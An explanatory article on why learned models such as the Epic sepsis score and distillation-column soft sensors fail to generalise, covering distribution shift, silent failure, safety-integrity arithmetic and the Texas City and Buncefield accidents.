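# Learned models in clinical decision support and industrial process control: why failures to generalise are costly, and how to guard against them

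## What the models do and what it means for one to fail to generalise

A learned model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer has fitted to past data. Hospitals use such models for clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, risk scores or recommendations. Refineries and chemical plants use them in process control, the automatic adjustment of valves, heaters and pumps to keep temperatures, pressures, levels and compositions on target. In both settings, a developer fits the model to records from particular sites and periods, and other people then rely on it for patients or operating conditions that those records may not resemble. A model fails to generalise when it performs worse in use than in its developer's tests.

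### A sepsis score

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. It is a leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. Many less serious illnesses share its early signs, so hospitals have turned to software to help detect it early. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released one widely installed product, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018 and revised it in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised version at four US health systems.

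Nurses record vital signs and the laboratory posts test results to the health record. Every 15 minutes the software uses the record to compute a score between 0 and 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. The revised version does this with gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a clinician, who looks at the patient and decides whether to order cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics. A false alert takes up the clinician's attention and may lead to an unnecessary course of antibiotics. If the software misses a case, the patient depends on staff to notice the illness without an alert.

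Checking the score also requires a rule for deciding afterwards who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria. Under these, a patient has a suspected infection if clinicians took a body fluid culture and gave the first of at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. The patient has sepsis if a standard organ-failure score also rose by two points or more between 48 hours before and 24 hours after infection was suspected. The rule therefore counts only patients whom clinicians eventually tested and treated for infection.

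### A soft sensor on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. A reboiler at the bottom boils the liquid, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, called reflux, runs back down the column and washes heavier components out of the rising vapour. More reflux gives a purer product and uses more energy.

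Purity is hard to measure continuously. A technician may take a sample to the laboratory once or twice a shift, whereas thermometers, pressure gauges and flow meters report every second or so. A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity, such as purity, from quantities that are easy to measure. To build one, engineers match months of laboratory results with the instrument readings taken around the time of each sample, and fit a function ŷ = f(x) that estimates the purity y from the readings x. The function then gives a new estimate every minute. A controller compares the estimate with the target value, or set point, and raises the reflux if the estimate is too low or cuts it if the estimate is too high.

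Suppose the set point is 99.0% and the estimate is 0.4 percentage points too high. Most industrial controllers keep adjusting until the reading matches the set point, so this one cuts the reflux until the estimate is 99.0% and the true purity is 98.6%. More generally, if the estimate has a constant bias b = ŷ − y, the loop settles where ŷ equals the set point r, and the true purity settles at r − b. The model's entire error ends up in the product, while the operator's screen shows the column on target. In the hospital, by contrast, a wrong score affects the patient only through a clinician's decision.

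### The layers of plant control

The soft sensor is one component in a stack of equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies describe that stack in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) using the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that numbers a plant's systems from 0 (field devices) to 5 (business networks). They use "operational technology" to mean programmable systems that act on the physical world.

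Sensors and actuators, such as thermometers and valves, make up the bottom layer. Basic feedback control sits on top of them. Its workhorse is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which takes the error e between set point and measurement and computes an output

u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt,

where the three constants K are tuning parameters. The integral term is what drives the remaining error to zero, and hence what passed the soft sensor's bias on in full. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that PID controllers dominate this layer but are difficult to tune for complex or time-varying processes.

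Model predictive control coordinates many such loops using an explicit model of how the process responds to each adjustment. At every step, it searches for the sequence of future moves predicted to best meet the control objective while keeping the process within its limits. It applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. In many plants, these moves are set points for the PID loops. A slower calculation may choose set points for the predictive controller for economic reasons, such as making less product while electricity is expensive.

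A learned model can be used at almost any of these points. The soft sensor replaces a measurement at the bottom, and a fitted function can replace the engineering equations inside model predictive control. Bloor and colleagues survey reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software finds a decision rule by trying actions, usually in simulation, and keeping those that lower a cumulative penalty. Researchers have used it to tune PID controllers and to keep the parameters of a predictive controller's model up to date. In Bloor's own design, a learned agent sets economic schedules and a predictive controller beneath it enforces the constraints. Bloor and colleagues also warn that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself address closed-loop stability or tracking without a steady offset, both of which plant operators expect from conventional control.

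Operators supervise all of this from a control room, where they watch trends, answer alarms, change set points and can switch a loop to manual. A separate safety instrumented system brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the normal controls are doing. It responds only to those limits, so it does not trip when a column makes impure product at an ordinary temperature and pressure. CISA says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. It places predictive models mainly in levels 0 to 3 and language models in the business networks above.

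Hospitals have no comparable stack of safeguards, and no independent device returns a patient to a safe state after a missed alert. However, hospital staff can examine the patient directly, whereas a plant operator cannot look inside a column.

### Degrees of authority

The same model can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous, depending on how much its output is allowed to affect. Its output has the least authority in shadow mode, which hospitals call a silent trial. The model runs on live data, and software records its outputs without showing them to anyone or acting on them. After the four health systems in Wong's study switched their alerts to the revised sepsis model, they kept computing the original model's scores in the background, so the investigators could compare both versions on the same patients.

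In advisory mode, a person decides whether to follow the model's recommendation. The sepsis alert works this way, as does a plant model that suggests a maintenance date.

A model that chooses set points has more authority. An operator may still have to accept each new target. Otherwise, the plant is running in closed loop, meaning that the model's output acts on the process without a person approving each action. Even then, conventional controllers carry out the targets and can hold them within fixed limits. A model has the most authority when it runs in closed loop and commands the valves itself, with no conventional controller in between. CISA similarly distinguishes passive from active systems, and urges caution with active ones because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

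A soft sensor's place in this ranking depends on how its estimate is used. If the estimate feeds an automatic controller, its errors move the valve without anyone's approval. The sensor is then in practice a closed-loop model, though an engineer might class it as measurement because it makes no recommendations and issues no commands. If the estimate only appears on a screen, the sensor is advisory, even if the fitted function is identical.

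### How widely hospitals and plants use them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. The list had 1,451 entries a year earlier. It is a poor guide to decision support on the wards because it records authorisations rather than clinical use and omits software outside device regulation (GigHz, *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology*, 2026, a press release about a peer-reviewed analysis of the list). Authorisation is also weak evidence of benefit. Researchers examined 1,357 devices cleared up to December 2025 and found only three that anyone had evaluated on outcomes such as mortality or readmission (TechTarget, *Less than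 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*).

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used 2025 survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals to estimate that 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients, a category that includes sepsis scores. About 57% had predictive AI integrated with the health record, compared with 71% in 2024, but the two surveys asked the question differently, so the difference is poor evidence of a decline. Wong and colleagues report that, by the company's own count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals ran the revised version of the Epic model and more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

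Comparable figures for process plants are hard to find. CISA's guidance lists established and potential uses together and gives no figures for either.

### Measuring performance

Someone must choose a threshold to turn scores into alerts, and a two-by-two table can then describe the results. The table below applies the rates that Wong and colleagues measured at the University of Michigan to 10,000 hospital encounters.

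| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| Not flagged | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 246 of 410, or 0.60. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 7,960 of 9,590, or 0.83. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 246 of 1,876, or 0.13. About seven alerts in eight are false, even with a specificity of 0.83, because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by more than twenty to one. A lower threshold would catch more cases and add more false alerts.

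The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. At Michigan the AUROC was 0.82, while the PPV for the same model on the same patients was 0.13. A supplier who quotes only the AUROC therefore tells the hospital little about its alert burden.

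Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a risk of 20% to a large group of patients, about 20 in every 100 of them will turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would make the predictions too low but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order.

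A soft sensor estimates a continuous quantity, so engineers usually judge it by the typical size of its error, such as the square root of the average of (ŷ − y)². They also check its bias, which a feedback loop passes on to the product.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

These measures describe a model together with a population. Write x for the inputs (vital signs, column temperatures) and y for the outcome (sepsis, purity). The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, i.e., between P(x, y) in the first setting and P(x, y) in the second. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

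P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y | x) = P(y)·P(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and each kind of shift changes a different factor.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a hospital opens a transplant unit, and the sepsis model begins to score patients with combinations of drugs and blood counts that were rare in its training data. In the plant, operators cut the column's feed rate by a third after demand falls, and the temperatures settle in a range that the soft sensor's training data barely covered. The physiology and physics that relate inputs to outcomes have not changed, so a model that had captured P(y | x) perfectly would still be correct. But a fitted model is accurate only where it had data, and the new cases fall where it had little.

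Prevalence shift is a change in the frequency of the outcome, P(y), while cases and non-cases each look the same as before, so that P(x | y) is constant. Sepsis incidence ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. If a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83 moves from the highest incidence to the lowest, its PPV drops from 21% to 7%, although it ranks patients as well as before. Its calibration also worsens. By Bayes' rule, the odds of every prediction should be multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, here about 0.29, so a predicted risk of 20% should become about 7%. Real hospitals seldom differ in prevalence alone, and in that study the site with the lowest incidence had a higher PPV than Michigan. Prevalence shift can also affect a plant's model for detecting failing pump bearings from vibration. If the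 plant switches to bearings that fail half as often but vibrate in the same way when they do, a larger share of the model's alarms will be false.

In the third kind, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y | x), changes by more than a new prevalence would explain. The original Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. If surgeons at a hospital start to give antibiotics routinely before operations, an antibiotic entry in the record becomes weaker evidence that a clinician suspects infection, and the risk associated with it falls. Catalyst deactivation has the same effect in a chemical reactor. As the catalyst loses activity, a given temperature and feed yield less product than they did when engineers fitted the model. Bloor and colleagues give this as an example of a mismatch between model and plant that develops over time.

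CISA uses "model drift" to mean a loss of accuracy over time as data arrive that the training set did not represent, and the term can cover more than one kind of shift. Distinguishing the kinds is useful because they are detected differently. Covariate shift can be detected from the inputs alone, but when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the inputs may still look normal, and the change can then be detected only from the true outcomes.

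Shift and generalisation failure are also distinct. A model may still perform well after a considerable shift, and it may perform worse than its test predicted without any shift if the test was flawed, for example because the developer scored it against labels that did not match a clinical diagnosis. Some errors are not generalisation failures either. A hospital that chooses a model with a tested sensitivity of 0.60 should expect it to miss about 40 of every 100 sepsis cases.

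### Silent failure

Some failures are easy to notice. If a thermocouple wire breaks, the reading jumps to the end of its scale and the control system marks the signal as bad. If the link between the laboratory and the health record goes down, an error message appears in place of the model's score. Staff then know that the model is unavailable and can fall back on a simpler method.

In a silent failure, the system keeps producing plausible outputs and nothing signals that they are wrong. For example, a thermocouple might read two degrees high instead of breaking. Or a laboratory might switch to an analyser that gives slightly different values for the same blood, while the sepsis score still arrives every 15 minutes and still falls between 0 and 100.

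Learned models are prone to failing without warning because most of them return a number for any input. A tree-based model sorts every patient into one of its existing branches, however little that patient resembles those in the training data. A linear soft sensor applies the same straight-line relationship at temperatures where nobody has taken a sample. Unless someone adds a separate check, these outputs look the same as well-founded ones.

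An error stays hidden until someone can compare the model's prediction with the true result. On the column, anyone who compares a biased soft sensor with the next laboratory sample will find the error within hours. In the hospital, a usable true result may never be available. An alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, and so help to confirm its own prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change after the new version came in. Missed cases are harder to find than false alerts. If the model and the staff both miss a patient with sepsis, and nobody orders cultures or antibiotics, the Sepsis-3 rule classifies the patient as not having sepsis, and the table counts the missed case as a correct decision not to flag.

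## Estimating the harm a wrong output can do

A biased soft sensor may waste a little steam on one column and spoil a whole shipment on another. The cost of a generalisation failure therefore depends on what people use the model for as well as on how wrong it is. A rough estimate multiplies four factors:

H = D · p · u · s

D is the number of times a year the site needs a correct output from the model. p is the probability that the output is wrong on such an occasion, given the distribution shifts the site is likely to meet. u is the probability that nobody notices the error until it has done harm, and s is the average harm when that happens. H is the expected harm per year, in the same unit as s, such as deaths, delayed treatments or dollars.

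Safety engineers do a version of this calculation for any hazardous system. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) explains that they usually define the operating conditions, list the hazards, assess the likelihood and severity of each harm, and decide how much risk society will accept before they design the system. Dietterich observes that machine learning developers more often start by gathering as much data as they can, much of it collected by other people for other purposes. This procedure does not ensure that the data cover the conditions in which an error would do the most harm.

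### What raises each factor

Models differ greatly in how often their output has to be right. A hospital needs its sepsis score to be right for every patient who develops sepsis, perhaps thousands of times a year. A controller relies on a soft sensor continuously, while a model that backs up an emergency shutdown might be needed once in a decade. If a model is needed often, harm from a fault can build up quickly, but staff also have many chances to find the fault. A faulty model that is rarely needed can run for years before an event tests it.

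Errors are most likely for events that the training data barely contain. Dietterich points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and that errors can be arbitrarily large where coverage was poor. This problem is acute in chemical plants. Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, note that dangerous abnormal events are so rare that few records of them exist, and that many are of kinds nobody listed in advance. They generate training examples by simulating how random disturbances move a plant in stages from normal operation to an unsafe state. A model trained this way depends on how accurately the simulation represents conditions that few engineers have observed.

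Rare events also make average test results misleading, because a safeguard is needed mostly when conditions are abnormal. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time in normal operation and 50% of the time during upsets, which take up 0.1% of the year. Its overall error rate is 1.05%, which looks acceptable. But if the plant needs the model only during upsets, p in the estimate should be 50%.

An error is likely to go unnoticed when harm follows quickly, or when people learn the true outcome late or never, as with a sepsis case that nobody tests for. Severity depends most on whether anyone can undo the harm. A refinery can often blend or reprocess impure product, but a hospital can't reverse a death and may not be able to reverse organ damage.

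### How engineers count hidden failures

Reliability engineers have long worked with equipment that can fail without anyone knowing. For example, a shut-off valve may stand open for years but must close in an emergency. If it seizes, the plant runs as before, and nobody discovers the fault until a technician tests the valve or an emergency requires it to close.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls this an undetected dangerous failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability that such a failure has occurred grows until someone finds and repairs it. Engineers average this probability over the interval between tests to get the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* equivalently defines PFD as the mean fraction of time the safety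 function is down. PFD does not depend on how often the plant needs the function, so the estimate of harm has to include that frequency separately.

The usual approximation takes one step to derive. Let failures occur at a constant rate λ per year, and let technicians test the equipment every T years. The chance of a failure in one interval is about λT. A failure is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The fraction of time spent in the failed state is therefore

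PFD ≈ λT / 2.

With 0.1 undetected failures a year and yearly tests, this gives 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05. (The exact formula for a constant failure rate gives 0.048.) With monthly tests it gives 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.004. Monthly testing shortens the average time a fault stays hidden from six months to about two weeks, though the equipment fails just as often.

Plants express the required performance as a safety integrity level, or SIL. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group concerned with the international standard IEC 61508, gives these bands for equipment that acts only on demand:

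| Level | Average PFD | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A safety system with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05 reduces risk by a factor of 20, which puts it in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 1. Testing the same equipment monthly raises the factor to 240, in the SIL 2 band. To qualify for either level, the system must also meet the standards' requirements for robust design and verification.

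This arithmetic assumes that every test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call that assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may require engineers to upset the process deliberately, which is often impractical or dangerous. HSE adds that some components, such as the canisters in explosion suppression systems, can't survive a test at all. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* splits the formula in two to allow for this:

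PFD ≈ ½ · C · λ · T + ½ · (1 − C) · λ · L

Here C is the share of faults that the test can reveal and L is the equipment's lifetime. If the monthly tests miss one fault in ten and the equipment lasts ten years, the first term is about 0.004 and the second is 0.05. The total, 0.054, is slightly worse than the result of perfect testing once a year. Faults that the test can't find contribute almost all of the risk, so testing every week would barely help.

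The 61508 Association works through a realistic case with three pressure transmitters, duplicated electronics and two shut-off valves. The system reduces risk by a factor of 717 if the tests are perfect, but by a factor of 295 when the calculation allows for imperfect tests. In one valve test it considers, technicians time the valve as it closes and inspect it, but do not check for internal leakage, which accounts for 15% of the valve failures in the association's data. The closest equivalent for a learned model is a validation set with no examples of the condition that later makes the model fail.

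### Applying the estimate to a model

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 sepsis cases a year and its model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 40% after a distribution shift. If nobody notices for six months, the model leaves 600 of 1,000 cases unflagged instead of 400, an increase of 200. Six months is the average delay with a yearly review. A monthly review that reliably detected the fall would cut the average delay to about two weeks and the extra unflagged cases to about 17. But in practice, outcomes take time to arrive, and a small monthly sample may not reveal the change.

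A nurse or doctor may still recognise the illness in a patient the model fails to flag. Suppose staff recognise 60% of unflagged cases in time. Then u is 0.4, and the 200 extra cases lead to 80 late treatments. If late treatment raised the risk of death by five percentage points, the failure would cause about four deaths. The 60% and the five percentage points are assumptions chosen to show the method. A hospital would have to estimate its own figures, and the result is very sensitive to them. If staff recognised 90% of unflagged cases, for example, the estimate would drop to one death.

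If a plant needs a protective layer, such as an automatic shut-off, once in ten years, and the layer is unavailable 1% of the time, the rate of unprotected events is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. Over a 30-year working life, one plant has about a 3% chance of such an event, and a company with 50 similar plants should expect one every 20 years. Whether those rates are tolerable depends almost entirely on the last factor, since an unprotected event could be catastrophic. Dietterich quotes an acceptable risk of death of one in 10⁸ hours for a truck on a freeway. Once in a thousand years is about eleven times in 10⁸ hours, so if every unprotected event were fatal, the layer would not meet that standard.

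The hospital's estimate and the plant's have the same form but need different evidence. The hospital can count its sepsis cases and measure sensitivity directly if it reviews enough records. The plant can't wait for enough emergencies to make a direct measurement, so its engineers must work from component failure rates.

Assigning a SIL to a learned model in the same way would be a mistake, because the PFD calculation covers random hardware failures, such as wear in a valve, whose rates engineers can look up in published data. A model that fails after a shift fails systematically, giving the same wrong output whenever the same inputs recur, and its failure rate depends on how often the site changes its drugs, instruments or feedstock. Unlike a valve, which either closes or does not, a model also usually gets worse gradually.

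The bands still give a sense of scale. A sepsis model with a sensitivity of 60% misses 40% of cases, so even if staff acted on every alert, it would reduce missed cases by a factor of 2.5 at most, while SIL 1 starts at a factor of 10. Wood points out in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that plants also have instrumented systems below that threshold, which contribute to safety but come with very little guidance for engineers.

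### Texas City: a level that appeared to fall

Two accidents in 2005 show how much damage a plausible but wrong reading can do. Both involved conventional level gauges rather than machine learning, but the gauges had the same role as a soft sensor, because operators relied on them for a quantity they couldn't see.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. In its final report, published in 2007, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without removing any. The tower's level transmitter covered only about five feet near the bottom. It calculated the level from the buoyant force on a submerged cylinder, assuming that the liquid had a certain density.

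Once liquid completely covered the cylinder, the force depended only on density. CSB's tests showed that the flooded transmitter would read 100% at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705, and 78% at 0.55, the value for the hot liquid at the base of the tower. The reading was in effect proportional to density, so it fell as the furnace heated the liquid and made it less dense, while the true level kept rising.

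| Time | Level displayed | Actual level, as CSB later calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The operator at the control board believed the reading because he thought the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Residue had left the sight glass unreadable for years, so operators could not check the level by eye. At 1:14 p.m. the tower overflowed. Relief valves sent the liquid to a drum whose stack was open to the air, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded at about 1:20. The explosion and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

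The CSB traced the wrong reading to calibration. Nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was used for a different process with a different fluid. In machine-learning terms, the relation between input and outcome had changed but the fitted function had not. The error also grew from small to large as conditions became more demanding. At ambient temperature, the flooded transmitter read slightly less than 100%, which would at least have suggested that the level was near the top of the transmitter's range.

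The reading was one of several causes of the disaster. The operators had departed from the startup procedure, which required them to send liquid out of the tower, and many had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more consecutive days. CSB also blamed budget cuts, poor training and the placement of occupied trailers. All 15 victims died in or near those trailers. Trust in the instruments had also weakened other safeguards. An earlier safety review had concluded that overfilling was not a credible scenario, citing the level transmitter and the alarm. Relying on a measurement can therefore make an accident more severe as well as more likely, if engineers stop designing for the event that the measurement is meant to prevent.

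Conditions outside the instrument can change u. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in 2025, lists only one of the original 26 recommendations as still open. It would require companies to review organisational changes, such as staff cuts, for their effect on process safety. An estimate that relies on an experienced second operator noticing an error is out of date once that operator leaves.

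If the plant had one unprotected event every thousand years on average, and each were as bad as Texas City, the expected annual loss would be $1.5 million and 0.015 deaths. Few managers would see any sign of that loss in a normal year.

### Buncefield: a level that stopped moving

The second accident happened on 11 December 2005 at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which consisted of the two regulators then jointly responsible for major accident hazards in England and Wales. A pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol overnight. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the control room screen kept showing the same level. The tank had begun to overflow by 5:37, and the vapour exploded just after 6:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one. The regulators noted that the harm to people could have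 been worse if the adjacent industrial estate had not been quiet early on a Sunday.

The tank's three high-level alarms all took their readings from the stuck gauge, so none sounded. An independent switch should have closed the valves and raised its own alarm, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it, so a test left the switch effectively inoperable. The formula for PFD assumes instead that a test restores equipment to working order.

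Staff had plenty of warning that the gauge was unreliable, because it had stuck 14 times since 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not always log the fault, and they never learned its cause. Because each repair appeared to work, nobody used the episodes to estimate a failure rate.

Comparing the tank's displayed level with the flow into it might have revealed the error. Shortly before the explosion, the pipeline's flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour. Even at the lower rate, two and a half hours of filling would have added about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, yet the displayed level did not move. The regulators noted that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when level and filling data disagreed. However, the supervisors could not see that pipeline's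 flow rate, and the tank's display was at or near the back of a stack of windows on their only screen.

*Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, put the damage from the Buncefield accident at more than $1.6 billion. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. An operator who counted only likely penalties would therefore leave out nearly all of the harm. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, investigators recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling and a systematic assessment of safety integrity levels using agreed methods.

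### One fault in many places

Buncefield's three alarms failed together because they shared a gauge. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and it can account for most of the calculated probability that a system fails. In the 61508 Association's example, either of two valves can stop the flow. If the valves failed independently, the association's formula would give a probability of about 0.00012 that neither closes. The example instead assumes that 10% of failures affect both valves at once, which raises the probability to 0.00105, almost nine times as high.

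Duplicating a learned model provides less redundancy than duplicating a valve, because both copies make the same error when given the same inputs. A second copy therefore offers no protection against a shift. Two different models trained on the same records, or fed by the same faulty thermometer, may also fail together. Multiplying their separate error rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both are wrong.

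The same problem arises across sites when many customers use one product, as 731 hospitals did with the revised Epic sepsis model. If 100 hospitals like the one above each have a 2% chance a year of a failure that adds 200 unflagged cases, the expected total is 400 extra cases a year, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, about two hospitals fail in a typical year, and more than ten almost never do. If one cause makes every hospital fail together, none fail in most years, but in about one year in 50 all 100 do, adding 20,000 unflagged cases.

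Linked failures are harder to handle even though the average is the same. If performance has deteriorated at every hospital, the hospitals can't find the fault by comparing results, and the supplier must help every customer at once. But one hospital that finds the fault can warn the rest, and a single correction may fix it for all of them.

How many sites a failure affects depends on its cause. A faulty software update or a new infectious disease could affect every hospital that uses a product, while a change in one hospital's antibiotic policy affects only that hospital. Engineers usually fit a soft sensor to the records of a particular column, so its failures are more likely to be local. Several models in a plant can still fail together if they depend on the same instrument.

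### The harm of not using the model

Most wrong outputs do far less damage than these accidents. If a soft sensor reads 0.4 percentage points too low, the controller makes the product purer than necessary and wastes some energy. A false sepsis alert often takes a few minutes of a nurse's time. But these small losses can add up. At five minutes each, the 1,630 false alerts per 10,000 encounters in the Michigan example would take up about 136 hours of staff time, even if none led to unnecessary antibiotics.

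Other safeguards also catch some of the serious errors, and an estimate that leaves them out will exaggerate the harm. Sudarshan and Seider note that safety instrumented systems usually prevent accidents, but that the shutdowns, maintenance and restarts they cause are expensive. Restarts are also dangerous, as Texas City showed, so a plant that shuts down at every doubtful reading lowers the risk of acting on a wrong one but raises the risk of an accident during restart.

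The stronger objection to caution is that withholding a useful model also does harm. Suppose that, of the hospital's 1,000 cases in six months, staff would recognise 70% in time without a model. With a model, they treat every flagged case promptly but become a little less vigilant, recognising only 60% of unflagged cases in time. A working model with a sensitivity of 60% then gives 600 + 0.6 × 400 = 840 timely treatments. After the shift, sensitivity falls to 40%, giving 400 + 0.6 × 600 = 760. The silent failure results in 80 fewer timely treatments, as before, but the hospital still does better than the 700 it would achieve without a model.

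The sensitivity at which the model stops being worthwhile follows from setting the two options equal. If staff recognise a share q₀ of cases without a model and q₁ of unflagged cases with one, the break-even sensitivity is

(q₀ − q₁) / (1 − q₁),

which here is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. Below that, the hospital would do better to switch the model off. If staff were just as vigilant with the model as without it, the break-even point would be zero.

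This calculation favours the model in two ways. It ignores the harm from false alerts, and it assumes that the model flags cases staff would have missed as readily as those they would have caught. If the model mainly flags patients who are already obviously ill, the benefit shrinks and the break-even point rises. Hospitals rarely know whether this is the case, because few evaluations measure patient outcomes. To decide whether to deploy the model, a hospital needs to estimate both the harm from a failure and the benefit lost by waiting, even though both are uncertain.

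## Why a model that works in one hospital can fail in another

A supplier can test a sepsis model thoroughly at its own sites and still know little about how often the model will be wrong at another hospital. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example because independent teams have tested both versions.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold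 of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases, so the model identified about one patient with sepsis whose treatment was not timely for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

Researchers at Northwell Health later pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The objection is fair, because the researchers' search ended in August 2025, before the largest validation of the revised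 version appeared. Results also varied too widely for a hospital to predict its own from the pooled figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites results for the first version that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

### Different definitions of sepsis

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from the labels. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan investigators, told Malcom that Epic's developers had counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Billing practice varies between hospitals and between departments, so two patients with the same illness could receive different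 labels. The Michigan team used public-health surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. They also discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said the two groups had defined sepsis differently; he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Because the Michigan team changed the label, the timing and the hospital at once, nobody can tell how much of the fall in performance each change caused.

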